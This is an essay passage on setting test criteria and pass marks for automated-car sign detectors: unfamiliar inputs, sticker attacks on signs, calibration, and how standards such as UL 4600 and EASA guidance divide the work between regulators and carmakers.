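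The monitor must also raise no more than one alarm per 4,000 km in total. If it raises one on every unfamiliar approach, those alarms will average one per 5,000 km, which leaves room for one false alarm per 20,000 km of familiar driving. The company can show that the monitor meets this last limit by driving 60,000 km without a false alarm.

These limits all depend on one approach in 1,000 being unfamiliar. If the true share is one in 100, the company may accept only one silent miss in 800, and the test becomes ten times as long. Alarms on unfamiliar approaches alone would also be eight times the total allowance for alarms. The company would then have to train the detector on more conditions instead of relying on the monitor.

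The withheld conditions also have to resemble the new ones that the car will meet later, and the National Academies point out that nobody can test this before deployment. To estimate how well a novelty detector will work, they suggest that engineers train it with more and more known novelties, measure its errors on held-back ones, and extrapolate the error curve. That estimate also assumes that the held-back novelties resemble those the car will meet.

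If the detector fails, the company can add the missed conditions to the training data. But those conditions are then no longer out-of-distribution, so the company needs a new withheld set for the next version.

### Stickers on 179 signs

A criterion for adversarial examples has to state what the attacker may do. Suppose the attacker has a copy of the car's software and may cover up to 5% of a sign's face with stickers of any colour. For each sign, a program has 24 hours on a specified computer to design the stickers. Testers then print the stickers, put them on the sign, drive past and count how often the complete recognition system misses the sign.

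The company can derive a limit from the damage one attack could do, though not from how often attacks happen. Suppose 200 cars of this model pass the sign each day, and it takes three days until someone removes the stickers or the company updates the software, for a total of 600 approaches. If the company accepts one injury per ten such attacks, and one missed sign in 100 injures someone, the cars can miss the sign at most ten times in 600 approaches, or once in 60. To show this with 95% confidence, testers need to attack 179 different signs without causing a miss.

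A serious weakness of this derivation is that the limit holds only against an attacker who picks a sign blindly. The stickers might work every time on one sign in 60 and never on the others. An attacker who can rehearse would choose the vulnerable sign, all 600 cars would miss it, and about six people would be hurt. A pass also shows only that this particular attack failed.

If the detector fails, the company may be able to keep it by responding within one day instead of three. That would reduce the number of approaches to 200, so the company could accept a miss in one approach in 20. It would need evidence that it can respond that fast, including on a weekend.

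### Confidence near 80%

A calibration limit should depend on how the car uses the detector's confidence score. Suppose the driving software slows the car when the detector's confidence is below 80%, and its designers assumed that at most a quarter of the reports just above that level would be wrong. At least 75% of those reports must then be correct, so the detector's confidence in them may be at most five percentage points too high.

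For each kind of weather, testers could collect 440 reports with a confidence close to 80%, each from a different sign. In fog, for example, the detector would pass if at least 346 of the 440 reports were right. A perfectly calibrated detector would pass one such test about 78% of the time, but with five kinds of weather it would fail at least one of the five tests about 70% of the time. With about 800 reports for each kind of weather, it would have an 80% chance of passing all five.

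The National Academies say that developers need comparatively little data to calibrate a model, but proving to someone else that it is calibrated in each condition takes more data.

Coverage is harder to turn into a pass mark. If the detector returns sets of possible signs, leaving "stop" out of the set for a whole approach counts as a missed sign. To guarantee that this happens at most once in 40,000 approaches, conformal prediction needs at least 39,999 calibration approaches in each kind of weather. The company could report coverage at a lower level, such as 95%, and the average size of the sets, but it couldn't use the injury limit to justify choosing 95%.

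If the detector fails only in fog, engineers can recalibrate it for fog, raise the confidence threshold below which the car slows down there, or exclude fog from the ODD.

### What a standard could fix

The table sorts the parts of these criteria by how strictly a standard could prescribe them.

| Property | Numbers it could fix | Methods it could require | Choices the company would have to justify |
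|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | The confidence level, here 95% | Count whole approaches in withheld conditions, and false alarms per kilometre | One silent miss in 80; one unfamiliar approach in 1,000 |
| Adversarial examples | Sticker area and computing time | Attack the complete recognition system on real signs and describe the attack | One miss in 60; three days to respond |
| Calibration | A minimum number of reports for each kind of weather | Compare confidence with accuracy where the car's behaviour changes | A gap of five points |

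The numbers in the second column make test results comparable but don't set how safe a car must be. For example, all suppliers could test with the same sticker area, even if some real attackers use larger stickers. The limits in the last column depend on the roads, the rest of the car and how much harm the company accepts, so one value wouldn't suit every car. A standard could still require the company to publish how it calculated them.

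### The case for common metrics

Hodge and colleagues call for a metrics standard that defines "requirements and methods for the verification and validation" of OOD detection. Because a single metric is unlikely to be enough, they also want a systematic way to combine several. In safety-critical applications, they consider missing few unfamiliar inputs more important than achieving a high AUROC. But too many false alarms would slow the system and make its operators distrust it. They propose no pass marks, so their standard would mostly belong in the table's methods column.

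Common metrics would let a carmaker compare suppliers. If one supplier promises at most one silent miss in 80 approaches and another promises 98% accuracy per frame, the carmaker can't tell which detector is better without testing both.

Fixed thresholds would also help outsiders check a company's claims. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to UL 4600, says that the standard requires an independent assessor, who may work for the company. The assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The company doesn't have to show the safety case to anyone else, and the assessment report states how far the safety case conforms to the standard without revealing its contents. The public could therefore know that a car conforms to UL 4600 without knowing whether its maker accepts one silent miss in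 80 or one in eight.

Koopman and Widen, who favour safety cases, give another argument for precise requirements. They warn that companies concerned mainly with compliance have a strong incentive to interpret definitions in the cheapest way. The meaning should therefore be explicit in the standard itself, not left to separate guidance. They are writing about the definition of safety, but their point applies at least as well to thresholds that developers choose themselves.

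Car regulation already includes fixed tests. Koopman and Widen describe the US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards as specific tests for specific safety features, and call compliance necessary but not sufficient. A fixed test for sign detectors could also be a minimum, and the safety case would cover everything beyond it.

### The case for judging each system separately

According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable risk levels. "We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman said when the standard came out (Mobility Engineering, *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, 2020). The standard deals instead with the quality of the safety argument.

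This approach makes sense partly because the right threshold depends on the system around the model. Hawkins notes, for example, that a car could use its satellite position to estimate whether a stop sign is likely, which affects how many false detections it can tolerate. Suppose a map tells the car about nine in ten of the signs that its detector misses. The detector could then be allowed to miss one sign in 2,000 instead of one in 20,000, and a fixed limit of one in 20,000 would reject a safe car. But the company would have to check that the map and the detector don't fail on the same signs. A newly installed sign with a new design, for instance, could be missing from the map and unfamiliar to the detector.

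A common metric can also reward the wrong behaviour. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a ground robot trained to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work normally under black ceilings, because ceiling colour is irrelevant to its task. An OOD detector that raised an alarm at every black ceiling would do well on a test that counts all changed images as unfamiliar, but it would stop the robot unnecessarily.

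Even a suitable metric can give false reassurance. Hodge and colleagues have noticed that people tend to treat metrics as a guarantee of safety, and warn that a system that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards. A detector that found 99% of stop signs would miss one every 500 km, 200 times as often as the limit in the illustration allows.

Pass marks also become outdated. A robust accuracy of 60% might have seemed a reasonable mark when the record on RobustBench was 66%, but the record has since risen to about 74%. How much this matters depends on how quickly a committee can change the mark. According to the unofficial guide to UL 4600, that standard was expected to be updated every year or two, with a transition period during which companies could use the older version. ISO has revised its SOTIF standard more slowly, so it would be better to put pass marks in a separate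 document that ISO could update more often. UL expects future standards for particular products to adapt UL 4600 to specialised uses, and a limit for sign detectors would fit well in one of those.

Koopman and Widen object more broadly to judging safety by a single figure. They imagine automated cars that halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths, which some of the people affected would find unacceptable. They would define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, which can include limits on individual risks. Their approach would therefore allow separate limits for fog, unfamiliar signs and stickers, as long as nobody averages them into one score.

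These objections are convincing against a universal pass mark but much weaker against a common test method. According to its scope, UL 4600 itself requires developers to create certain documents, for example a hazard log, but lets them use any reasonable approach to find the hazards. A standard could likewise require a record of silent misses for each test condition and leave the company to argue that the numbers are low enough.

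### Reporting, secret tests and graded limits

One compromise is to require companies to report their results but set no pass mark. Every supplier would use the same method to measure silent misses, false alarms and calibration in each kind of weather, and carmakers would set their own limits. If a carmaker builds its own detectors, there is no customer to compare the figures, but a regulator could do so. NHTSA asked Tesla how far its system could detect objects in fog and glare only after a series of crashes. If reporting had been required, the agency could have had those figures when the system went on sale.

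Another compromise is to have an outside laboratory run the test and keep the images secret. The National Academies ask only for a separate team, which could belong to the developer. An outside laboratory would have less reason to choose easy conditions, and suppliers could not tune their models to the test images.

The laboratory would have to cap the number of attempts. A detector exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing the test with 840 approaches by luck. With ten attempts, each on a new set of approaches, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 40%. Reusing the same approaches would avoid this problem, but the supplier would learn something from every result.

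Keeping images secret doesn't ensure that they are unfamiliar to the model. In Hawkins's example, the developers started with a network from an autonomous truck, which may have been trained on conditions missing from the new training data. Hodge and colleagues raise the same concern about large general-purpose models, whose training data comes from many sources. Such a model may already have been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar signs. It would then read them correctly, but the result would overstate how well it handles signs that are new to it. The laboratory would need to know what data earlier versions of the model were trained on, and a supplier that bought its starting model may not know this.

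A standard could also set limits that depend on how much harm an error can do. The National Academies argue that error rates should be much lower where errors can cause more severe harm. Suppose one in 10,000 missed wildlife warning signs leads to an injury, compared with one in 100 missed stop signs. If the car meets both signs equally often and the same injury limit applies to each, a detector allowed to miss one stop sign in 20,000 could miss one wildlife sign in 200. The test for the wildlife limit can therefore be 100 times smaller.

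A committee could sort signs into a few such grades so that companies could concentrate their testing on the signs that matter most. But a company could avoid a lot of testing by moving a sign to a lower grade, so the committee would have to assign the grades itself or make companies justify each choice with accident data.

### How aviation divides the work

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has drafted *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* that prescribes much of the process but leaves thresholds to the applicant. EASA asks the applicant to record requirements for a learned component's performance, reliability and resilience, and for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. The applicant derives these from the larger system's requirements, which come from the aircraft's.

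EASA is more specific about how the applicant should work. The applicant has to define the component's ODD through measurable parameters, which for a camera could include brightness, contrast and blur, and experts review the ranges. If new requirements emerge during development, such as a lower limit on blur for the detector, the applicant has to pass them to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

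The guidance also grades how independent training and test data must be. EASA expects strict independence if a component's failure would be critical, but it might accept some overlap in less critical uses.

Carmakers could adopt this division of work, but it would leave them more to decide than it leaves applicants in aviation. An aviation applicant can derive the detector's limit from a fixed number, such as the limit on catastrophic failures per flight hour mentioned earlier. Under ISO 21448, a carmaker chooses its own acceptance criterion for the vehicle, so if it also chose the detector's limit, it would be setting both numbers itself.

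In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for regulating AI, which covers AI that assists people or works with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). It planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA expects the new rules to maintain the current level of safety, but confirming this will take years of use.

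A limit set by the applicant is also more useful if an authority can reject it. According to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA checks cars against specific tests, mostly for conventional vehicles, and otherwise looks for defects that it can link to a pattern of losses. An American carmaker could therefore set a very lenient limit for silent misses, and the regulator might not examine it until people had been hurt.
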